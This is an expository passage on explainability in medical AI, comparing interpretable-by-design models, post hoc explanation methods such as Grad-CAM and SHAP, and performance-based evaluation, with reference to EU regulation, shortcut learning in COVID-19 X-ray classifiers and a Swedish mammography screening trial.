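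Still, someone has to recognise a false rule. Any doctor knows that asthma is not protective, but few could say whether a small dip in the curve for blood sodium reflects a real medical effect or an accident of record-keeping. Fifty-six graphs are also a lot to check, and the readmission data had thousands of attributes. A doctor could read the largest contributions to one patient's score in the readmission model, but could hardly read all of it.

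### Networks that name findings or compare cases

An additive model is interpretable only if people understand what each input means. A radiologist would learn nothing from a curve showing how the brightness of a single pixel in an X-ray affects the prediction, so people who want interpretable models for images have had to redesign the neural network.

In a concept bottleneck network, as Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues describe it in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the computation has two stages. A deep network turns the image into a short list of named findings, called concepts, each usually with a number between 0 and 1. A simpler function then computes the diagnosis from the list alone, without access to the image. For pneumothorax, the network might report 0.9 for a visible lung edge, 0.8 for missing lung markings beyond it and 0.1 for a heart pushed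 to one side. The second stage could be

z = −4 + 3 × (edge) + 3 × (missing markings) + 2 × (shifted heart)

which gives a z of 1.3 and a score of 0.79. The radiologist may look at the image and decide that the "edge" is only a fold of skin. She sets that finding to 0, and the score falls to 0.20. With an ordinary network she could only accept or reject the score.

To train such a network, developers need X-rays on which someone has labelled every finding as well as the diagnosis. They can train the two stages separately, or together by minimising

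L = λ × (penalty for wrong findings) + (penalty for wrong diagnoses)

The number λ sets how much the findings matter. If λ is 0, the model is an ordinary deep network whose "findings" need not mean anything.

Prototype networks compare parts of a new image with parts of old ones. Rudin describes a design by Chen, Li and colleagues, who added a layer to the end of a deep network. During training, this layer picks out typical pieces of the training images for each class, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. Given a new image, the network finds the regions most like its stored pieces, multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class. A version for chest X-rays could show the radiologist a stored lung edge beside the matching region of her patient's image, with the number of points the match added to the score. Rudin prefers this to a post hoc explanation,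 which another program produces afterwards, because the network actually computes its scores from these comparisons.

Both designs are only partly readable. In a concept bottleneck, nobody can follow how the deep network classified a lung edge as visible. In a prototype network, the deep network determines what counts as similar, and it might match two regions because both contain a chest drain. But the radiologist can check a named finding or a matched region against the image, which she can't do with millions of weights.

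### The European Medicines Agency's conditions

The official EU text closest to Rudin's position is the *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU market. The agency prefers transparent models, to strengthen fairness and accountability and to prevent bias. It considers a model transparent if someone can fully trace the flow of information within it. This standard is much stricter than the AI Act's transparency requirement, which a good manual may satisfy.

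The EMA recognises that several of the best-performing types of model are opaque, and it may accept one if the developer shows that transparent models have "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". The developer should also supply a general rationale for the model, details of its design, tuning and test results, and an advance plan for monitoring it and managing the risks of its opacity. Wherever possible, the developer should use post hoc explanation methods with the model. If a company intends to use an opaque model late in a medicine's clinical development, the agency wants it tested on newly collected data.

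Like Rudin, the EMA makes the developer justify a black box, but its test is stricter in one respect. Rudin's rule would allow a black box that is slightly more accurate than any interpretable model. The EMA's wording seems to rule out the black box if an interpretable model is slightly worse but good enough.

These are considerations for companies that develop medicines, and the EMA has no power to classify medical software. The pneumothorax network would concern the agency only in special cases, such as when a drug company used it in a trial to measure whether patients' lungs had re-expanded. The agency would have no authority over a hospital's use of the same network for its X-ray queue. So an EU body has already adopted something like the interpretable-by-design view, but not for the devices that radiologists use.

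### Accuracy on patient records

The EMA's condition and Rudin's rule both depend on how much accuracy a readable model loses. For tables of patient data, that loss looked smaller in 2015 than it does in 2026.

*TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A method gains points by beating others on a dataset, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. In June 2025 the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a later additive model of the kind Caruana used, had 1,292 points, and the leader, a neural network, had 1,569. In the November 2026 ranking in *TabAbax* (2026), which covers 99 methods on 51 datasets, the EBM has 1,254 points and the leader, Kumo-Tabular, has 1,957. At those ratings the leader should beat the EBM in 98 or 99 of every 100 comparisons. Ratings from different years are only roughly comparable, because they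 depend on which methods take part. But the leading methods have changed, and most are now tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many other tables.

Elo reflects how often a method wins, not by how much. *TabAbax* also reports how far each method's error is above the best method's on each dataset. On average, the best method's error is 21% lower than the EBM's and 17% lower than that of LightGBM, a widely used program for boosted trees. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.85, a 21% cut in error would bring it to about 0.88. This gap is modest but not negligible, and for a model that decides who gets an intensive care bed, it could lead to deaths.

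The benchmark's datasets come from many fields, so hospitals may lose less accuracy by using interpretable models. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (2023) presents GroupFasterRisk, an algorithm that builds points scores doctors can add up by hand. From MIMIC III, a large collection of intensive care records, it produced a 15-variable score in which 25 points mean a 1.1% risk of death and 46 points mean 8.6%. The researchers found such scores as accurate as the black-box models of 2023. Newer foundation models do not always outperform older methods on hospital data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, an older boosted-tree program, scores 0.819 on MIMIC against 0.792 for the foundation model TabPFN-3, and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU, another intensive care dataset. TabPFN-3 is ahead on small diabetes and heart disease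 datasets.

Readable models may also stay more accurate when patients change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built an additive model with terms for pairs of inputs. It ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 datasets. They then removed a region from the middle of each of 40 datasets, trained on the rest and tested on the missing region. Their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM (p = 0.006). This is encouraging for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training data, but the gaps were artificial, and all 40 tasks involved predicting a quantity rather than a diagnosis. The model also starts with a term for every pair of inputs, which for Caruana's 46 measurements would mean 1,035 heat maps instead of ten.

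Rudin was right that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is not inevitable on tabular data, and on some clinical tasks there may still be none. But the best black boxes of 2026 are generally more accurate than the best additive models. A provider that rejects an interpretable model for this reason may well be right, but should have to show the accuracy figures for its own task.

### Accuracy on images, and leakage

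Evidence on images is thinner. Rudin wrote that prototype networks were approximately as accurate as the deep networks they came from, but she gave no scores and was reporting on her own group's work. Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that concept bottlenecks that need no expert labels still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks. Other versions have often matched opaque networks, but researchers dispute how they do so.

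The dispute is about information leakage, which happens when a concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. Suppose developers leave the chest drain off the list of findings for pneumothorax and train both stages together. Many training patients with pneumothorax already had a drain, so the network can lower its training loss by reporting 0.95 for "visible lung edge" when the image shows a drain and 0.60 when it doesn't. A radiologist would read both numbers as "probably there". The model looks interpretable but still uses the drain as a shortcut. With the other findings as before, it scores pneumothorax at 0.81 for the patient with the drain and 0.60 for the one without, who has not yet been treated.

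Parisini and colleagues define leakage as how much more a learned concept reveals about the diagnosis than the true finding does. In one of their experiments, the correct answer was yes whenever either of two simple concepts was present. When they set λ to 0.01, so that training barely penalized mistakes about concepts, the values for the first concept resembled the final answer more than the concept itself.

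They also examined concept embedding models, which represent each finding with a long list of numbers instead of one and often match the accuracy of ordinary deep networks. They found that the extra accuracy came mainly from leaked information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise argues that these models may be less interpretable than plain bottlenecks.

Leakage is easy to miss because it does not directly hurt accuracy, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. Parisini and colleagues think it can make a model unsafe in a clinic. They imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, meaning how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so training may encode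 that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

One way to prevent leakage is to train the two stages separately and turn each finding into a yes or no before passing it on, which leaves no room for hidden information. The model can then use only the listed findings, so it will be less accurate if the list lacks something important. Espinosa Zarlenga defends some leakage on the grounds that real lists are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can name every relevant finding in advance or pay experts to label them all, so a model without any leakage is often impractical. In an experiment on photographs of birds, the models that limited leakage lost the most accuracy as the list got shorter. He proposes keeping what he calls benign leakage, by training the network to diagnose well even after someone has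 replaced all of its findings with the correct ones, so that human corrections still improve the diagnosis.

This is a good answer to the worry that corrections will backfire. It helps less when a radiologist wants to know why the score is 0.81, because the list she sees still leaves out part of the reason. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list can fully explain its predictions, with or without leakage. Such a list can't fully explain the diagnosis, but a leak-free bottleneck at least shows everything that went into the score, which is more useful to someone who has to oversee the model.

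It may be possible to avoid leakage without such a loss. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a design that accounts for how findings occur together. To check it for leakage, the researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels carried no information, and retrained the model. If it could still classify images well, it must have been getting information some other way. In this and a second test, their model showed no sign of leakage, whereas a design that needs no expert labels leaked strongly. The researchers were testing their own model, and it would need a similar check on medical images before a hospital could rely on the result.

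### A comparison that would settle the question

A fair comparison for the pneumothorax network would use the same archive of X-rays, time and computing power to train an opaque network, a prototype network and a concept bottleneck that passes on only yes-or-no findings. Comparing a 2026 deep network with a readable model from 2015 would prove little. Rudin criticizes comparisons of a 1984 decision tree with modern deep learning for the same reason.

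The researchers would test all three models on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images. They would count missed cases separately for patients without a chest drain, since a model that uses the drain as a shortcut would miss more of them. They would have to decide beforehand how many extra misses to accept for a readable model, perhaps one per hundred cases, because otherwise each side could claim that the same result supported its view. They would also have to test the bottleneck for leakage and measure how well radiologists do with each model, since a slightly less accurate model that they can correct may lead to better diagnoses. The answer would apply to pneumothorax on chest X-rays and might differ for mammograms.

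No EU rule currently requires a device company to compare its black box with an interpretable model. Rudin's milder proposal would come close, because it would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The EMA already expects developers of medicines to show something similar. A device company only has to record in its technical file the trade-offs it made to meet the AI Act's requirements, and if it never tried an interpretable model, it may have no trade-off to record.

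## The view that deep networks can be explained after the fact

A manufacturer can keep its deep network unchanged, with no loss of accuracy, and use a post hoc method to give doctors reasons for its outputs. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, make the fullest medical case for explaining clinical AI. They concede that explanations from a model that is interpretable by design are usually more accurate than those from an added method. But they expect such models to perform worse than neural networks on many tasks, and they think some approximate explanations are worth having.

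### Why doctors and patients might need reasons

Doctors rely on blood tests even though nobody can explain why one patient's result came out as it did. Chemists know only which reactions produce such results in general. Amann and colleagues point out that AI with explanations could offer both kinds of understanding, by ranking the inputs that matter most across all patients and listing the inputs that mattered for a particular patient. The list would tell a doctor more about the AI's output than she knows about a blood test result.

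A doctor would need an explanation because some errors remain even after a device has passed its trials. Explanations rarely expose random errors, according to the paper, but they may expose systematic ones, which arise when the patients in the training data differ from those now on the ward. A doctor who can see that the sepsis program flagged a pregnant woman mainly because of her white cell count, which pregnancy raises, may discount the flag and report the problem. Without that explanation, the doctor may follow the flag for fear of blame.

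A program that recommends cancer treatment might be designed to maximise survival, while the patient would rather have less pain. If the doctor cannot tell what the program optimises for, the doctor and patient may not notice the mismatch. Amann and colleagues conclude that good performance without explanation is acceptable only where explanation is impossible.

Andreas Holzinger's group in Graz also asks how good the explanation is. In *Causability and explainability of artificial intelligence in medicine*, Holzinger, Langs and colleagues (2019) accept that doctors often cannot explain their own decisions, but want them to be able to retrace a machine's decision on demand. They use "causability" for how well an explanation gives a particular expert a causal understanding in a particular setting. By this measure, a heat map that highlights exactly the right pixels is still a poor explanation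 if the radiologist cannot tell what to make of them. In *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, Holzinger (2021) therefore wants doctors to be able to ask the system "what-if" questions.

Plass, Kargl, Holzinger and colleagues apply this view to programs that analyse scanned tissue slides in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* (2023). One such program reports the percentage of tumour cells that carry Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. They want it to mark every cell it counted, so that a pathologist can check the percentage and click on the mistakes. They also argue that a manufacturer cannot prove a black box scientifically valid under the IVDR. That seems too strong, since a company could show in independent groups of patients that an output tracks a disease without knowing how the program produced it. But the marked cells would let a notified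 body check the count directly.

More recent advocates of after-the-fact explanation link it to the AI Act's rules on human oversight. A June 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, *The EU AI Act*, recommends "explainability dashboards" to counter automation bias. In September 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggested that a radiology system might meet Article 14 with visual explanation tools and confidence measures. Both papers offer these tools as ways to comply, but Article 14 does not require them.

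### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) took much the same calculation that adjusts a network's weights in training and applied it to the pixels of a single image. The weights stay fixed, and the computer works out how the network's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. One pass backwards through the network gives a value for each of the 50,176 pixels of the chest X-ray, and software colours the pixels with the largest values to produce the simplest kind of saliency map.

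It measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the network's response to a lung edge levels off once the edge is clear enough. On an X-ray with a very clear edge, brightening a pixel slightly would change nothing, so the edge would get no colour even though it had raised the score. A later method, Expected Gradients, deals with this by comparing the patient's image with reference images:

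φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i in the patient's image, x′ᵢ is its brightness in a reference image, perhaps from a healthy patient, and f is the network's output. The computer takes the derivative at a random point on the path between the reference image and the patient's, and averages over many such points. The edge now gets credit for the part of the path where it was still raising the score.

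Maps of single pixels are detailed but often look much the same whichever diagnosis they are meant to explain. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, showed this with a photograph of a cat and a dog. Their method works further up the network, at the last layer that still keeps track of position. That layer holds many coarse grids, and each grid records where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM first gives every grid a weight, the average effect that its N cells have on the score z:

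αₖ = (1/N) × Σ ∂z/∂Aₖ(i, j), summed over all cells (i, j)

Then it adds up the weighted grids and replaces negative totals with zero:

map(i, j) = max(0, Σ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j)), summed over all grids k

Suppose the pneumothorax network has three grids at this layer. The first responds to lung edges and has a weight of 0.5, the second to chest drains with a weight of 0.8, and the third to normal lung markings with a weight of −0.4. A cell on the lung edge, where the first grid holds 2 and the others 0, gets 1.0. A cell over the drain, where the second grid holds 3, gets 2.4. A cell over healthy lung is negative and stays uncoloured. The map is brightest on the drain, which should worry the manufacturer. Making the map doesn't require knowing beforehand what any of the grids responds to.

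The map is blurry, however. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm wide, wider than the rim of air in many small lung collapses. A coloured cell also shows where the network found something, but not what it found.

Grad-CAM supports the claim that a network can be explained without making it less accurate. An older method, CAM, required developers to rebuild and retrain the network, which raised its error in classifying everyday photographs from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM does not change the network, so the error stayed at 30.4%. Grad-CAM's heatmaps also helped untrained people pick the better of two networks that gave identical predictions.

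### SHAP

SHAP is a common choice for explaining predictions made from tables of measurements. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They took a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players and used it to divide a model's output among its inputs.

Suppose a patient has low blood pressure (A) and a high white cell count (B), and the sepsis program scores her 0.60. Its output is 0.10 with neither finding, 0.30 with A alone and 0.20 with B alone. How much of the rise of 0.50 is due to each? The answer depends on which finding comes first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders:

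| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The doctor sees that blood pressure added 0.30 and the white cell count 0.20, which together make up the whole rise. For M findings the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

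The sum runs over every set S of findings that leaves out finding i, |S| is the number of findings in the set, and v(S) is the output when the program is given only those findings. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. With two findings in total, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain a model's output as a sum of credits given to its inputs, only SHAP has three properties. The credits sum exactly to the output, a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination of inputs. Other methods of this type, including the popular LIME, can violate at least one of these properties.

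A fair division can still mislead a doctor. In the example, the two findings reinforce each other. Separately they add 0.20 and 0.10, and having both adds another 0.20, which SHAP splits equally. Suppose a second program gives 0.40 with A alone and 0.30 with B alone, but matches the first when both findings or neither are present. SHAP produces the same credits for it, 0.30 and 0.20. If the doctor suspects a faulty blood pressure cuff and subtracts A's credit, she will expect a score of 0.30. The second program would give 0.30, but the first would give 0.20.

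SHAP also requires the program's output with a finding missing, but most programs cannot run with gaps in their inputs. The usual solution is to fill each gap with values from other patients and average the results. Many versions treat the inputs as independent for convenience, so they may run the program on unrealistic cases, such as a pregnant woman of 80. With 50 measurements there are about a million billion combinations, so in practice software samples some of them and estimates the credits.

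### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the sepsis program would not have flagged this patient if her heart rate had been 92 instead of 118. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They had the GDPR in mind, and wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The method suits companies that want to keep their model secret, because it needs only the model's outputs.

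To find a counterfactual, a computer can look for an input x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

distance(x, x′) + λ × (f(x′) − target)²

The first term keeps x′ close to the real patient x, and the second pulls the output towards the target, such as a score just below the alarm threshold. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching the target. There is usually more than one counterfactual. A lower white cell count might also have prevented the flag, and so might being thirty years younger, though a patient can't change their age. Someone has to decide which inputs may change and which counterfactual to show.

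For images, the smallest change that flips the output is often a pattern of pixels too faint for a radiologist to see. Researchers therefore train a second network to make changes that look realistic, such as removing a visible lung edge. A counterfactual is probably the easiest of these explanations for a patient to follow, but the heart rate of 92 only describes what would change the program's output. It does not mean that slowing her heart would prevent sepsis.

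### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease very accurately on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used post hoc methods to find out what such networks had learned.

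The researchers trained their own networks on data like those in the published work. The 408 positive images came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, so any difference between the sources would perfectly separate positive from negative images. The networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Simpler networks did no better. A second set of networks, trained on the Spanish images, also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though all of their training images came from one region.

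Saliency maps made with Expected Gradients suggested why. Some highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would hope, but many highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers then trained a pair of networks to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back, penalising them when an image converted both ways did not match the original. These networks changed the haziness of the lungs, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they also added and removed side markers and altered the image borders.

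To test these clues, the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and ran both images through the classifier again. For the negative image, the log odds of COVID-19, the value z that goes into the final formula, rose by 13.85, enough to move a score from 0.001 to 0.999. For the positive image, z fell by 5.63. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size almost never changed z this much. Moving the shoulders of a negative image to the upper corners, where they tended to be in the positive images, raised z by 6.57.

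The external test had already exposed a problem, and the explanations identified it. Explanations may matter more when a network does well on the external test. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both collections, so a network could use it as a shortcut and still do well at the second site. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of disease, and that explainable AI should be required before clinical use.

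The researchers trained these networks themselves. DeGrave said that hospitals probably made little or no clinical use of the published ones, according to a 2021 account by the Allen School, the computer science department at the University of Washington. Saliency maps are only one way to search for shortcuts. A 2023 study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used classifiers that each look for one suspected shortcut. These classifiers could separate positive from negative images in a popular COVID-19 collection using only differences in sharpness and contrast. A saliency map might well miss these differences, because blur affects the whole image rather than one region.

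### Auditing a network and explaining one result

The COVID-19 study is strong evidence that post hoc methods can help engineers audit a network, but much weaker evidence that a radiologist should see a map beside each patient's score. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only across many. An auditor can compare thousands of maps, so one or two misleading ones will not matter much, and can test a suspicion by swapping markers. A radiologist with a queue of patients has only one map for each and cannot run that experiment.

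The case for explaining single results rests more on the trouble that doctors and other staff have with unexplained alerts. In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) studied a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher when it detects a cardiac arrest. Fewer than 1% of calls involve a cardiac arrest, and dispatchers recognise about 75% of those. On recorded calls, the system alone found more cases than dispatchers did, and faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately.

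A panel of researchers and practitioners suspected a lack of trust in the system, which raised many false alarms and gave no reason for them. One remedy would be to use LIME to highlight the words that most influenced an alert. LIME would remove words from the transcript, run the system again on each altered version, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results. If the word "snoring" were highlighted, a dispatcher might recognise it as the gasping that can follow a cardiac arrest and ask about the patient's breathing.

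The trial didn't test this, so it remains a reasonable guess, and fewer false alarms might have worked as well. The paper also argues that a dispatcher who gets an alert without a reason can only comply or refuse, so the system drives the decision rather than really supporting it. If a company sells its product as decision support, explanations may be part of what makes that description true.

The 2022 paper is more cautious than the one from 2020, although Amann led both. It argues that there is no valid objection to including explanations that are sound, well validated and easy to understand. That condition is hard to meet, because the methods must show what the network computed and help clinicians catch its errors. The paper warns against making explainability a legal requirement and recommends assessing each system separately. People who agree with it could therefore accept the narrow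 reading of the AI Act as a minimum and still want explanations for the sepsis program.

### Draft Annex 22

The official EU text closest to this view covers medicine factories. In July 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on a new annex to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. Inspectors from the EMA and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, had drafted the annex. Under the heading "Explainability", the draft *Annex 22* says that when a company tests an AI model for a critical task, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to each decision. "Where applicable", the company should use techniques such as SHAP, LIME or heat maps to highlight those features. Someone must then review them before the company approves the test results, to make sure that the model relies on appropriate ones.

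When a camera system rejects cracked vials, the reviewer can approve the test if the heat maps fall on the cracks. If they fall on the glare from a lamp that happened to be on when the cracked vials went past, the model has learned a shortcut and the reviewer should object. DeGrave and colleagues carried out this kind of audit, except that the draft does not require a follow-up experiment such as moving the lamp. It also does not require the system to explain individual rejections to workers once it is running.

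The annex covers computer systems used to manufacture medicines and their active substances, if the systems directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It does not cover diagnosis, so it does not apply to the pneumothorax network. Even within factories, it applies only to models that stop learning before use and always give the same output for the same input. A trained image network can meet both conditions. The draft also says companies should not use generative AI for critical tasks.

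That exclusion may change. The consultation on the annex closed in October 2025. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, companies that responded favoured allowing generative AI, and the EMA planned a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to gather advice on developing the text. The trade journal European Pharmaceutical Review expected a final version in 2026. The annex was apparently still a draft on 19 October 2026, when IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), an AI vendor's guide for drug companies, described its checklist as preparation for rules the EU had not yet adopted.

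## The view that proven performance matters more than explanation

People who put performance first think hospitals should judge a neural network the way doctors judge drugs, by whether patients get better. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it helps is still uncertain. Under draft Annex 22, a drug company would have to check which features its AI model relied on when it rejected a vial, even if nobody fully understands how the drug inside works.

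### London's argument from medical practice

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing is a better reason for trust than an explanation. He accepts that experts in some fields should be able to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will hold, because engineers understand nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors understand far fewer, and plausible theories have often led them to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In a trial among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed more lung cancer than those who did not, and more of them died.

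He adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several diseases draws on associations from experience that she may be unable to explain, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. If hospitals accept this from doctors, opacity alone is a poor reason to reject a neural network.

London's last premise is that choosing a less accurate tool harms patients. Suppose an opaque network misses 10% of collapsed lungs on X-rays and an interpretable one misses 15%. Among 300 trauma patients with a collapsed lung, the interpretable model would miss 15 more. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that it has a benefit that makes up for this harm.

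London also has an answer to the asthma case. The model that gave asthmatic patients a lower risk of dying from pneumonia was right about what its data could show, which was who dies given the care that hospitals usually provide. Nobody had tested whether it could identify who needs that care. He would therefore limit every system to the exact task on which it has proved accurate. He thinks readable models carry a danger of their own, because a doctor who can see an association may mistake it for a cause and act on it.

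I think this is correct, but a limit on use only helps if someone notices that the two uses differ. The researchers in the 1990s meant to use their model to decide which patients to admit, and they noticed the problem because they could read a rule.

### Babic and colleagues against mandatory explanations

London objects to requiring either interpretability or explainability. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) object more narrowly to any rule that would make post hoc explanations a condition for selling a medical device.

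Like Rudin, Babic and colleagues argue that a simpler model that imitates a black box may not give the real reason for the black box's output. They say it gives the doctor "ersatz understanding", the feeling of having understood. Rudin concludes that hospitals should use interpretable models, whereas Babic and colleagues conclude that regulators should ask for better evidence of safety and effectiveness.

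They then dispute the expected benefits of explanations. Doctors are unlikely to trust a method whose explanation differs greatly when a few pixels change. Explanations also won't make it much easier to establish who was responsible for a mistake, because the investigator would have only approximations to work from, and a modern device may chain together several black boxes. Doctors may also use an explanation to build a misleading story that fits what they already believed, and become overconfident. If the law allowed only models that a simple explanation can approximate well, it would exclude some of the most accurate ones, especially for images and genetic data.

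These premises are not equally strong. The point about imitation fits LIME well, but Grad-CAM calculates its map from the network's own values without a second model, so if its maps mislead, there must be another cause. Whether a rule reduces accuracy depends on how strict it is. Adding a Grad-CAM map does not change the network's scores, so a rule could force a company to give up its best model only if it also required the explanation to be faithful, and a rule without that requirement would achieve little.

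They want regulators to ask how a device performs in the hands of its intended users, rather than for explanations, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Most AI devices in the United States had reached the market by a route that usually requires no trial, because the company only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and see how the output responds, which is close to the "what-if" questions that Holzinger wants.

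They make an exception for rationing. If a program predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

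### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for putting performance first comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, which is hard to sustain where radiologists are scarce. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), a deep learning system trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Among the first 80,000 women, this reduced the number of readings by 44%.

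Radiologists saw the score for every mammogram. If it was 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, each scored from 1 to 98, but only after reading the images without the marks. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reproduces an example in which a red circle labelled 84.0 surrounds a mass that turned out to be a 5 mm cancer. The system gave no reason for marking an area as suspicious.

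The final results are in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the percentages. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

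| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference between 80.5% and 73.8% is statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the difference in interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is not. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20% in exchange for the reduced workload, and the upper bound of 18% is just within that limit. ecancer reported a 12% reduction without mentioning this uncertainty.

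With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later. The two figures should be similar if the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years. Chance may explain part of the gap, and some of the extra cancers might have surfaced in later years. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Lång and colleagues raised this concern themselves, because in the interim data the AI group had 60 cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, against 38 in the other group, and some cancers of this type never progress. Data from later screening rounds should help explain the gap.

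Still, this is a large randomised trial in which an opaque network halved much of the reading work and, as far as anyone can tell, did no harm. No radiologist needed to know how it computed a score. The trial did not test explanations, though, because no group of radiologists used the AI without the marks or with fuller reasons. The marks also showed radiologists where to look, so they could judge the area themselves, which doctors using the sepsis program could not do.

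The scores worked partly through automation bias, the tendency that the AI Act warns overseers about. Lång and colleagues expected high scores to make radiologists more willing to call a woman back and low scores to make them less willing, and they designed the trial to exploit this. False alarms did not increase, so they saw no sign of harmful automation bias, but they warned that it could develop later if radiologists come to rely on the system too much.

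### Networks that recognise the hospital

The main objection to relying on proof of performance is that the proof may not hold outside the setting where it was obtained. An aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, but a network is used with different scanners, patients and habits in each one. In the Swedish trial, 16 mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre read images from one make of mammography machine, with one version of the AI.

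In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the chest X-ray network CheXNet and trained it on images from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

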